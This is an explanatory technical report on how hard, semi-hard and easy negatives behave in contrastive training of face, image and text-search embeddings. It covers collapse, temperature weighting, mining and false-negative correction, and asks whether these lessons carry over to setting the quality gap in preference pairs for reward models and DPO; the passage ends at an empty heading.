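# Hard and easy negatives in contrastive learning as a guide to designing preference pairs

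## Negatives, preference pairs and the argument that connects them

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparison. The developer shows the network an item (the *anchor*), a second item that matches it (the *positive*) and one or more that do not (the *negatives*), and adjusts the network until the positive scores higher than the negatives. Preference learning, which developers use to bring language models into line with people's judgements, also uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Developers must decide how much worse the worse answer should be. For over a decade, engineers in image recognition and search have had to make a similar choice about how closely a negative should resemble the positive. Many now avoid both the easiest negatives and the very hardest, but it is less clear whether this makes sense for preference data.

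### Anchors, positives and negatives

Face recognition gives the plainest case. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network that turns a photograph of a face into an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers that one can treat as a point in space. Photographs of one person should land close together, and photographs of different people far apart. Each training example is a triplet: a photograph of some person (the anchor), another photograph of the same person (the positive) and a photograph of somebody else (the negative). Write d(a, p) for the squared distance from anchor to positive and d(a, n) for the squared distance from anchor to negative. The loss on one triplet, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

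max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

where α is a fixed margin, 0.2 in their experiments. The loss reaches zero once the negative lies further away than the positive by at least that margin. Much therefore depends on who the stranger is. A person of another age and build will probably make an easy negative, one that the network already places far off. The anchor's sister, photographed in the same light, makes a hard one.

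Text search works the same way. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained one encoder for questions and another for passages, and scored each passage by the dot product of its embedding and the question's. In one of their examples, the anchor is a question about who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the positive is a passage about the actor Sala Baker, who played the villain Sauron. A keyword search would struggle to find this passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy". The negatives come from the rest of the collection, about 21 million Wikipedia passages. A passage on potato farming would be an easy negative, and a passage about the heroes of the same films would be a hard one.

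Karpukhin and colleagues compared several sources of negatives: random passages, the positives of other questions, and passages that BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, ranked highly although they did not contain the answer. Their best model used the positives of other questions in the same training batch, plus one BM25 passage per question. With s⁺ for the score of the positive and s₁⁻ to sₙ⁻ for the scores of the n negatives, their loss is

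−log( exp s⁺ / (exp s⁺ + exp s₁⁻ + … + exp sₙ⁻) )

The fraction is the probability that the model would pick the positive from the candidates. This loss developed from noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), a method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to distinguish data from samples of a known noise distribution.

Nobody had checked most of those 21 million passages against the questions. A question-answering dataset typically lists one or two passages that answer each question, and Karpukhin and colleagues treated all the others as irrelevant. A passage that answers the question but serves as a negative is a *false negative*.

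### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, one of which is labelled as better. That answer is the *chosen response* and the other is the *rejected response*. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, the chosen response might explain that air scatters blue light more than red, and the rejected response might claim that the sky reflects the sea. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers start from a model already trained on good demonstrations, sample two answers to each prompt and ask people which they prefer.

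Turning those labels into a training signal requires some assumption about how people choose. The common one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assigns every answer y to a prompt x a hidden quality q(x, y), and it assumes that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ with probability

σ( q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the *quality gap*. With a gap of 0, the two responses are equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, the better response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. The assumption therefore implies that some pairs will have *wrong labels*, which name the worse response as chosen, and that these become rarer as the gap widens. Because the quality is hidden, designers estimate the gap using outside measures such as human ratings or another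 model's scores. A gap of 1 on a five-point rating scale need not equal a gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates the hidden quality. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, R(x, y). With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the reward-model loss on one pair is

L_RM = −log σ( R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) )

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Developers then tune the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from the model they started with.

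*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result. Suppose a language model maximizes reward under a penalty of strength β for moving away from a fixed reference model. The best such model, π, gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

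R(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalizing term that depends on the prompt alone. It would be very expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) )

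Each of the two terms inside σ is an *implicit reward*, which measures how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Their difference is the *model margin*, which measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen response.

The quality gap and the model margin are different quantities. Every human reader may find one answer far better than the other while the model being trained does not favour it. A "hard pair" can therefore mean a pair with a small quality gap or a pair with a small model margin, and the term is of little use unless it is clear which is meant.

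### Why designers build in a gap, and how

One practical reason to build a quality gap into preference pairs is that it makes them easier to label. To rank two strong answers, a person has to read both closely, check their claims and weigh merits that may conflict, and may still have to guess. A strong answer and a weak one can often be ranked at a glance. Judgements of near ties also seem less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of ten people after three days, in which "slightly better" judgements were reversed more often than "much better" ones. If the way a pair was made already settles which answer is better, nobody has to judge it, which saves money. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a price of $3,000 for 10,000 human-judged examples.

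Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between two answers can improve a model even when neither answer is as good as what the model already writes. They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available language model, using pairs of answers from weaker models. Imitating the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. Imitating a strong model can also stop helping. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further imitation of the reasoning of Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made the Allen Institute for AI's own model worse. Its developers kept those answers as chosen responses and deliberately paired them with much poorer ones.

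A *gap-built pair* is a preference pair constructed to have a known quality gap. The simplest way to build one is to take the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected response from a weaker one. Geng and colleagues paired the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with the 1.5-billion version and used model size as a proxy for quality instead of a judge. The Olmo 3 developers used a much larger size gap, pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model's response is better only on average, so a pair is mislabeled when the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer.

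The quality gap within a preference pair can differ from the average gap between the two models that produced it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, call the gap within a pair the sample-level delta and the gap between models the generator-level delta. They point out that two pairs from the same two models can differ enormously. They had a language model rate written-out solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. On that measure, answers from a 7-billion-parameter model beat those from its 3-billion sibling by 0.96 points on average, and answers from the 32-billion version beat the 3-billion model's by 2. Choosing the two models therefore sets only the average gap, and individual pairs vary around it. In this report, "quality gap" without further qualification means the gap within one pair.

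A designer who can score answers can sample many for the same prompt and pair the best with the worst, or with the second best for a smaller gap. If the scorer consistently misjudges some kind of answer, the preference labels will reflect that error. Geng and colleagues describe an earlier open training recipe of this kind, Tülu 3. Its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The scoring cost about $10,000. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from the model being trained and ranked them with a reward model.

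Another way to build a preference pair is to take a good answer, or the input that produced it, and corrupt a copy. Zhu and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They used its answer to a question about the intact image as the chosen response and its answer to the same question about a distorted copy as the rejected one. They discarded cases where the two answers were identical, which reduced about 16,000 image-question pairs to roughly 8,000. No person or outside model ranked the answers. Adjusting the distortion gives some indirect control over the gap between the two answers, but a slightly noisy image may or may not cause a mistake. With plain text, one could delete a step from a proof or change a number in a summary.

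### The transfer argument

These recipes make it easy to widen or narrow the gap, but published advice differs on how large it should be. Lee and colleagues recommend the largest possible gap between the two generating models. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, also recommend focusing training more on pairs with substantial differences than on pairs with minor ones. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the hardest negatives could matter most. They treat rejected responses as negatives and rank them from a random, unrelated answer (easiest) to a wrong answer that the model produces at low temperature, a setting that favors its most probable output (hardest). Zhu and colleagues found that a medium distortion worked best.

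Contrastive learning seems to offer a way to decide, because its practitioners ran into trouble at both ends of the scale. The argument for borrowing their answer has four numbered premises, with the fourth drawn as a conclusion from the others:

1. Negatives that the model already separates from the positive give little gradient, and so teach it little.
2. The closer a negative is to the positive, the likelier it is that its label is wrong.
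3. Preference losses work like contrastive losses, with the chosen response in the place of the positive and the rejected response in the place of the negative.
4. So the most useful preference pairs have an intermediate quality gap.

Premises 1 and 2 come from the older field, contrastive learning. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes random negatives as a weak learning signal and the search for harder ones as the source of the false-negative problem. It also reports a proposal that the ideal negative should be easy to confuse with a match for the query but distinct in meaning from the positive. Schroff and colleagues had already reached their own compromise in work on faces. They used what they called *semi-hard* negatives, which are images of other people that lie further from the anchor than the positive does, but by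 less than the margin α.

Some algebra supports Premise 3. With a single negative, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in the search loss by exp s⁺ turns the loss into −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻). This is the reward-model loss if s⁺ and s⁻ are a reward model's scores, and the DPO loss if they are the implicit rewards. Zhu and colleagues made the comparison with a single negative and suggested that their method might count as a special form of contrastive learning. The Olmo 3 developers take the same view when they describe preference tuning as "a stage of contrastive learning".

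If the whole argument is sound, results should improve as the quality gap in the pairs widens from zero, then peak and decline. Experiments can check this by training a separate model on each range of gaps, using pairs that are otherwise alike. The following sections test the premises in turn, starting with what happens to the gradient when a negative is too easy, and then compare the prediction with experiments that vary the gap.

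## Why easy negatives stop teaching

After each batch of examples, a neural network's training program computes the *gradient*, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An example with a gradient of zero changes nothing, however often it appears. According to premise 1, negatives that the model already separates from the positive have gradients close to zero. One can check this by hand for the triplet loss.

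### Where the triplet loss cuts off

Write f_a, f_p and f_n for the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative, so that d(a, n) is the squared length of f_a − f_n. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, differentiate the loss that FaceNet uses, max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α). With respect to the negative's embedding, the slope is

2(f_a − f_n) if d(a, n) < d(a, p) + α, and 0 if d(a, n) > d(a, p) + α

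Once the negative lies beyond the margin, the slopes of the loss with respect to the anchor, positive and negative embeddings are all zero. The weights affect the loss only through these embeddings, so the gradient for the weights is exactly zero too.

If the positive is at a squared distance of 0.4 from the anchor and the margin is 0.2, a negative at 0.9 has a loss of max(0, 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2) = 0. The loss is also zero at 0.7 and 1.5. A negative at 0.5 has a loss of 0.1, and one at 0.3 has a loss of 0.3. Schroff and colleagues introduced the terms for these cases. Negatives beyond 0.6 are easy, those between 0.4 and 0.6 are semi-hard, and those closer than 0.4 are hard, because the stranger's photograph is then closer to the anchor than the second photograph of the same person is.

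Most random negatives are easy. FaceNet scales every embedding to length 1, which places all the points on a sphere. In *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017), Wu, Manmatha and colleagues point out that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 apart. With 128 dimensions, the standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.06, so if the embeddings were spread evenly, about 95% of random negatives would lie between 1.29 and 1.54 from the anchor. Even at 1.29, the squared distance is about 1.7, far above the cut-off of 0.6 in the example. Real embeddings do not spread perfectly evenly, but the distances that Wu and colleagues measured between unrelated product photographs also formed a bell shape, which narrowed as training went on.

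They then tested how much the choice of examples matters, using about 120,000 photographs of products sold online. With random sampling, the trained network's nearest match showed the same product for 37.5% of the test photographs. With semi-hard negatives and the same loss, the figure was 61.0%. With an older loss that uses pairs instead of triplets, the same change raised the figure from 30.1% to 49.4%.

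A weakness of semi-hard selection is that the band is narrow. Schroff and colleagues used batches of about 1,800 photographs, which gave them many candidate negatives for each anchor. As the network improves, fewer negatives fall inside the band. Wu and colleagues suggest this is why FaceNet's loss fell much more slowly after a certain point, and why the final system took 80 days to train.

### Collapse, and why FaceNet avoided the hardest negatives

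Easy negatives contribute nothing, but Schroff and colleagues reported that replacing them with the stranger nearest to each anchor early in training could produce a *collapsed* model. Such a model gives every photograph the same embedding, so it cannot tell people apart.

Collapse can lower the loss. If the chosen negative is always closer to the anchor than the positive is, every triplet has a loss above α. When all the embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and the loss falls to exactly α. The differences f_a − f_p and f_a − f_n are then also zero, which makes the gradient zero, so ordinary training can't separate the embeddings again.

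Wu and colleagues explain how this collapse happens. The push on a negative has length 2‖f_a − f_n‖, so it shrinks as the negative gets closer to the anchor, while the pull on the positive has length 2‖f_a − f_p‖. In the example above, the pull is about 1.26, but a very hard negative at a squared distance of 0.01 receives a push of only 0.2. If training consists of such triplets, the pull outweighs the push and the points gather in one place.

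The direction of the push also becomes unreliable when two points are very close. It depends on the difference between their embeddings, and training adds random noise to both. This noise barely changes the direction when the points are far apart, but when they are very close, it can be larger than the difference, and the push may go in any direction. Wu and colleagues simulated this and found that the direction varied most for the closest negatives at moderate noise levels.

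Their own method, *distance-weighted sampling*, draws negatives from the whole range of distances. Let D be the ordinary, unsquared distance from anchor to negative, and q(D) the density of that distance among evenly spread points. The probability of choosing a negative is proportional to

min( λ, 1 / q(D) )

Dividing by q(D) makes rare distances come up as often as common ones, and the cap λ limits how often the very closest negatives appear. The method raised the share of correct nearest images from 49.7% to 53.4% with FaceNet's loss. With Wu and colleagues' better loss, the share rose only from 61.0% to 61.7%. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from no longer using random negatives, and much less from the exact distribution of the harder ones. With the older pair loss, the method did worse than semi-hard negatives (39.2% against 49.4%), which Wu and colleagues attributed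 to settings they had not managed to tune.

Xuan and colleagues found another cause of collapse. A network cannot move one embedding alone, because changing its weights moves the embeddings of similar images in similar ways. When the anchor and a negative are already close together, pulling the anchor towards the positive tends to pull the negative along too. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 makes this worse. If two points on the sphere nearly coincide, a cosine-based loss pushes them in a direction almost perpendicular to the surface, and rescaling cancels most of that push. Xuan and colleagues tracked individual triplets over the first dozen training steps and saw the hard ones move towards the point where all three images have the same embedding, as their calculation had predicted.

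The repair was to drop the positive from the loss whenever the negative lay closer to the anchor than the positive did, and only push the negative away. Training on the hardest negatives then no longer collapsed. On a collection of hotel-room photographs, the share of queries whose top result showed the right hotel rose from 18.8% with semi-hard negatives to 29.2%. For cars it rose from 67.9% to 73.4%, and for clothing from 90.6% to 90.9%. The gain was largest for the hotels, where many triplets remained hard late in training.

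These results help separate two problems that are often conflated in advice against using the hardest negatives. Training can become unstable, as just described, and the hardest "negatives" are often not negatives. Schroff and colleagues mentioned both problems, and warned that mislabelled and poorly taken photographs would dominate a search for the hardest examples in the full training set. Xuan and colleagues used images that already had class labels, so nearly all of their negatives should have been true negatives, yet training with the ordinary loss still collapsed. Instability therefore doesn't require wrong labels, and a better loss can fix it, but a loss that pushes negatives apart more effectively would not help with mislabelled photographs.

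### Softmax losses and the temperature

The loss that Karpukhin and colleagues used for text search belongs to a family called *InfoNCE*, now the common choice for embedding models. Its usual form divides every score by a constant τ, the *temperature*:

L = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁⁻/τ) + … + exp(sₙ⁻/τ) ) )

The scores are typically cosines, which run from −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions to 1 for embeddings that point the same way. Let P_i be the softmax probability of negative i, that is, exp(s_i⁻/τ) divided by the denominator of the fraction. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiate the loss and obtain

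∂L/∂s_i⁻ = P_i / τ and ∂L/∂s⁺ = −(P₁ + … + Pₙ) / τ

Each negative's gradient weight is thus its softmax probability times the shared factor 1/τ. The weight pulling the positive closer equals the sum of the weights pushing the negatives away.

Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the cosine similarities are 0.8 for the positive, 0.6 for a hard negative and 0 for an easy one. Dividing by the temperature gives 8, 6 and 0, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 1. These sum to about 3,385, so the hard negative has a probability of about 0.12 and the easy one about 0.0003. The hard negative therefore has about 400 times the weight of the easy one. The easy negative is typical of random negatives, which cluster at a distance of √2, equivalent to a cosine of 0.

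InfoNCE has no cut-off beyond which a negative's weight becomes zero. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so in this example it is 0.4 for the positive and 0.8 for the hard negative. FaceNet's loss would give that negative a gradient of zero, because the gap of 0.4 exceeds the loss's margin of 0.2. InfoNCE still gives it a weight of 0.12, and gives the easy negative a tiny one.

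The temperature τ sets how steeply the weight rises with similarity. In the example above, the ratio between the two weights is exp((0.6 − 0.0)/τ), which grows quickly as τ falls. Wang and Liu trained image encoders without labels at several temperatures, froze the encoders, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could recognize objects from the embeddings. The table lists the accuracies on two image collections next to this ratio.

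| Temperature | Weight of the hard negative relative to the easy one | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | about 5,300 | 51.8 | 71.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 56.4 | 75.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| Infinite (equal weights) | 1 | 39.3 | 48.1 |

Accuracy peaks at an intermediate temperature τ. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes a triplet loss with a margin of 0 that depends only on the nearest negative, and Wang and Liu's models learned nothing useful from it. False negatives probably cause part of the decline at low temperatures, because their method treats every other image as a negative, even images of the same kind of object.

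Wang and Liu also tested the loss in the bottom row of the table, which weights all negatives equally, on only the 4,095 nearest negatives, about 8% of the images in CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 55.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.1% to 74.3% on ImageNet-100, close to the best results with InfoNCE. Leaving out the easy negatives recovered nearly all the benefit of softmax weighting. This supports a strong form of premise 1, because the easy negatives lowered accuracy when they had the same weight as the rest.

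One can also emphasize hard negatives more without changing the temperature. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) gives each negative an extra weight proportional to exp(βs), where s is its similarity to the anchor and β controls how strongly the weighting favors hard negatives, and combines this with a statistical correction for false negatives. In a comparison in *Synthetic Hard Negative Samples for Contrastive Learning* (Dong, Long and colleagues, 2023), a standard method reached 52.0% on CIFAR-100, the correction alone 53.8%, and the correction with the added weighting 58.7%. Dong and colleagues also tried to make harder negatives by blending the embeddings of existing ones, but this did not help by itself (51.9%), so a negative that scores as hard is not necessarily informative.

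### Mining negatives for text search

Random sampling rarely finds hard negatives in a large text collection. Suppose that 100 of the 21 million passages in Karpukhin and colleagues' collection are hard to tell from the right answer to a given question. Only about one in 1,600 random batches of 128 passages would then contain any of them.

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, connected this scarcity to slow training. They start from the known result that the estimated gradient is least noisy when each example's probability of being drawn is proportional to the length of its gradient. For common ranking losses, a negative with almost no loss also has almost no gradient, so random sampling mostly draws negatives that this rule would rarely select.

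Their method, ANCE, finds negatives using the model being trained. A second process regularly encodes the entire collection with a recent copy of the model and builds a search index. For each query, the training program picks a negative at random from the 200 highest-scoring passages in this index, after removing known positives. Encoding the collection took about ten hours in one of their tasks, so they refreshed the index only once every 10,000 batches and trained on slightly outdated negatives between refreshes.

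Xiong and colleagues measured what share of each method's training negatives were among the 100 passages that were hardest for the trained model on a given query. For random negatives, the share was zero. It was also zero for the hardest negatives within a batch, because the hardest of a few random passages is still easy. BM25, the keyword method, reached 15%, and ANCE began at 63% and rose to 100%. With random and in-batch negatives, the loss and gradient were both close to zero, while ANCE's gradients were orders of magnitude larger.

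ANCE also improved search quality. On a benchmark of real web queries, the measure was *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage and counts 0 if none is in the top ten. Random negatives gave 0.261, BM25 negatives 0.299, a mixture of the two 0.311, and ANCE 0.330. Part of ANCE's lead comes from having first trained on BM25 negatives. A model that started the same way but went on to random negatives reached 0.280, so the fairer comparison is 0.280 against 0.330. In a commercial search engine, switching to ANCE improved retrieval by 14% to 18%.

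### What embedding models do in 2025 and 2026

Mined negatives have since become routine, but developers still use easy ones too. *KoVRE* (2026), which describes a model for searching images of Korean document pages, pairs each query with seven mined hard negatives and uses the other pages in the batch as easy ones. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) uses posts that a member saw but did not engage with as hard negatives, and other posts in the batch as easy ones. The easy negatives add very little computation because the model has to encode those posts anyway, and LinkedIn's engineers report that they make training more stable.

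In large numbers, though, easy negatives can outweigh the hard ones. If the InfoNCE example above had 1,000 easy negatives instead of one, the hard negative's weight would fall from 0.12 to 0.09, and the easy ones together would have a weight of 0.23. *RzenEmbed* (2025) argues that most of the learning under the standard loss goes into trivial distinctions for this reason. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) tests the problem directly by comparing two versions of a sentence encoder. One had a separate loss term that gave each hard negative a push of fixed size, and the other added the hard negatives to the InfoNCE denominator. The second version ranked search results slightly better but was much worse at telling a sentence from its negation. *KoVRE* addresses the same problem by adding a bonus to each mined negative's score inside the loss, which raises that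 negative's weight.

A negative that was hard at the start of training may be easy a day later. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) describes a way to replace such negatives with little extra computation. The loss calculation already produces each mined negative's current score, so the training program compares that score with the starting one and, if the negative is no longer difficult, replaces it in the next step. Like ANCE's refreshed index, this method treats hardness as depending on both the item and the current state of the model, which is also how both loss functions define it. A designer who wants to apply premise 1 elsewhere would need to know what the model in training already gets right, which can't be determined from the items alone.

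Developers also limit how hard a negative may be. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) accepts only negatives that score below 95% of the positive's similarity to the query. With a positive at 0.8, the ceiling would be 0.76. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) lists other recent models with similar rules, and *KoVRE* drops any negative that scores well above the positive. Below such a ceiling, harder negatives still seem to work somewhat better. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) tested negatives that a language model wrote in a chain of steps, with the later steps changing fine details while staying on topic. Training on negatives from the late steps gave a ranking score of 59.8 out of 100, against 59.0 for the early steps and 59.5 for a random choice, so the differences are small. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* and *KoVRE* both describe their ceilings as a way to keep out false negatives, and neither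 gives unstable training as the reason.

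## Why the hardest negatives are often mislabelled

Most negatives in a search dataset have no label. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) note in *RocketQA* that MS MARCO, a dataset of real web queries used to train many search models, contains 8.8 million passages but only about 1.1 labelled positives per query. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* that MS MARCO's annotators looked at a few passages from a baseline search system and picked out the relevant ones. Every other passage counts as a negative by default, even if it answers the query just as well.

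Random sampling seldom picks one of these hidden matches, because they are rare in the whole collection. Mining picks them much more often because it selects passages that resemble the query, and passages that answer a query usually resemble it. This is the reasoning behind premise 2, and a small calculation shows how strong the effect can be.

### How similarity concentrates the hidden matches

Suppose a query has 10,000 unlabelled candidates, and 1% of them match it. Suppose also that the model's similarity scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the true negatives and 3 for the hidden matches. The table shows which candidates remain if a designer keeps only those above a minimum score.

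| Minimum score | Hidden matches kept | True negatives kept | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 98 | 1,571 | 6% |
| 2 | 84 | 225 | 27% |
| 3 | 50 | 13 | 79% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before scoring, the odds that a candidate is a hidden match are 1 to 99. A hidden match is about 370 times as likely as a true negative to score above 3, so the odds for a candidate that scores above 3 are about 370 to 99, a probability of about 79%.

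The result depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. If the hidden matches centred on 1 instead of 3, only about 15% of the candidates above 3 would match, and if the scores were unrelated to relevance, the share would stay at 1%. Mining with a better model therefore produces more false negatives, and a method that mines with the model in training may produce more of them as that model improves. The result also depends on the shape of the curves. A collection with many near misses, such as passages about the right event in the wrong year, would have more true negatives at the top, so the share would rise less steeply.

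### Correcting the loss without labels

Image encoders trained without labels encounter false negatives even in random batches. If there are ten equally common kinds of object, on average one random "negative" in ten shows the same kind of object as the anchor. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) found that an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a labelled set of small photographs in ten classes, was more accurate when they used the labels to draw negatives only from other classes. Most unsupervised training has no labels, so they looked for a way to estimate the loss with true negatives alone.

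Let w = exp(s/τ) be the amount that an item with similarity s adds to the denominator of InfoNCE, where τ is the temperature. Let ρ be the share of the data that belongs to the anchor's class. Write A for the average of w over all the data, A⁺ for its average over items of the anchor's class, and A⁻ for its average over true negatives. Since the data is a mixture of the two groups,

A = ρA⁺ + (1 − ρ)A⁻, and so A⁻ = (A − ρA⁺) / (1 − ρ)

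The ordinary loss sums w over N random items, which estimates N times A. The *debiased* loss uses N times A⁻ instead. With w⁺ for the positive's own term, it is

L = −log( w⁺ / (w⁺ + N·A⁻) )

Both averages in the formula for A⁻ can be estimated without labels. The random items in the batch give an estimate of A, and the known positives give an estimate of A⁺. For images, these positives are typically copies of the anchor with a different crop or different colors. The designer has to estimate ρ or try several values. Because noise could make the estimate negative, Chuang and colleagues never let A⁻ fall below exp(−1/τ), the value for an item pointing directly opposite the anchor.

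Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.8 for items of its class and 0 for true negatives. Then w is about 4.95 for the hidden matches and 1 for the true negatives. If ρ is 0.1, A is 0.1 × 4.95 + 0.9 × 1, or about 1.395. The hidden matches are 10% of the items but account for 35% of the sum. The correction gives (1.395 − 0.495) / 0.9 = 1, the correct value for true negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, the hidden matches would account for more than 99% of the sum, so a loss that emphasizes hard negatives also emphasizes false negatives.

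Putting averages inside the logarithm is an approximation that becomes exact as N grows. Correcting the loss exactly for a finite N would require at least N positives for every anchor. Chuang and colleagues prove that the error of their approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N + 1/√M, where M is the number of positives used to estimate A⁺.

The correction raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points on STL10, a partly labelled collection of photographs. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and therefore far fewer hidden matches per anchor, it raised accuracy by only about one point, from 73.58% to 74.6%. Sentence encoders improved on four of six tests. These experiments used random negatives, so they don't show what happens when a designer looks for hard ones.

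### Hard sampling and the limits of the correction

Chuang and colleagues' correction is the one that Robinson and colleagues combined with their extra weight for hard negatives. Ideally, they would draw each negative n from the distribution

q(n) ∝ exp(β·s(n)) · p(n), restricted to items of a different class from the anchor

Here p(n) is how common item n is in the data, s(n) is its similarity to the anchor after scaling by the temperature, and β is the *concentration parameter*. When β is 0, all true negatives are equally likely and the method reduces to the debiased loss. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the true negative nearest to the anchor. In practice, the training program reweights the items already in the batch instead of drawing new samples. The reweighting takes two extra lines of code.

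Restricting the average to different classes again requires labels that the program lacks, so Robinson and colleagues use the same subtraction as before, with weighted averages in place of A and A⁺. They still subtract the share ρ, but the weighting changes the correct share. By Bayes' rule, it is ρ·Z⁺/Z, where Z is the average of exp(β·s) over all the data and Z⁺ is its average over the anchor's class. In the example above, hidden matches make up 10% of the total weight at β = 0, 35% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 2. Subtracting only 10% therefore removes too little, and the shortfall grows with β. The corrected average is about 2.1 at β = 1 and 3.8 at β = 2, when the true value is 1.

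"Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples" compares four encoders trained on STL10, with and without hard sampling and with and without a correction for false negatives. The encoder with both was the most accurate. Hard sampling alone and the correction alone gave similar results, and both beat ordinary training. In a larger comparison with 510 negatives per anchor, the full method beat ordinary training on STL10 by 7.3 percentage points and the best version with only the correction by 3.2. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 3 and 1.9 points, while on CIFAR-10 a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew.

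Hard sampling helped on STL10 even without the correction, so the benefit of the harder true negatives must have outweighed the damage from the false ones. Mining can therefore be worthwhile even when many of the hard examples are false negatives.

### What happens when someone checks the mined passages

In text search, people and stronger models can read the mined passages to count the false negatives. Qu and colleagues examined the top-ranked passages without a positive label for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were "actually positives or highly relevant". The introduction to their paper describes all 70% as positives, which is a stronger claim. A highly relevant passage that doesn't answer the question is still a true negative, and probably a useful one, so the share of false negatives in their sample may have been well below 70%.

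Qu and colleagues then measured the effect on training, again using mean reciprocal rank. Without mined negatives, their model scored 0.333. Adding unfiltered mined negatives lowered the score to 0.260, while adding filtered ones raised it to 0.364. The filter was a *cross-encoder*, a network that takes the question and the passage together as input. It is too slow to search millions of passages but more accurate than comparing two embeddings. They kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1. For the question of how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the filter removed the second-ranked passage, which explains the conversion, and kept the fourteenth, which is about processor speeds.

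Unfiltered mining does not always do this much harm. On the same benchmark, Xiong and colleagues' ANCE improved on random negatives without a filter. One possible reason is that ANCE draws its negatives at random from the top 200 passages, and hidden matches are probably less common at rank 150 than at rank 5. Consistent with this, Qu and colleagues' filter removed a larger share of passages near the top of the ranking.

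*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler filter, which discards any candidate negative that scores above a set percentage of the positive's score. *NV-Embed* (2024) and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* both set this ceiling at 95%. A relative ceiling adapts to each query. If the labelled positive scores only 0.5, the limit is 0.475, whereas a fixed limit of 0.76 would let almost everything through.

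*Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports that a 95% ceiling improved the average score by 2.33 points over no ceiling. Moving the ceiling between 95% and 98% made little difference. Thakur and colleagues object that the rule cannot determine whether an individual passage is a true negative. If the positive scores 0.8, a correct answer in unusual wording might score 0.7 and stay among the negatives, while a near miss at 0.78 would be removed even though it is a true negative.

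### Relabelling with language models

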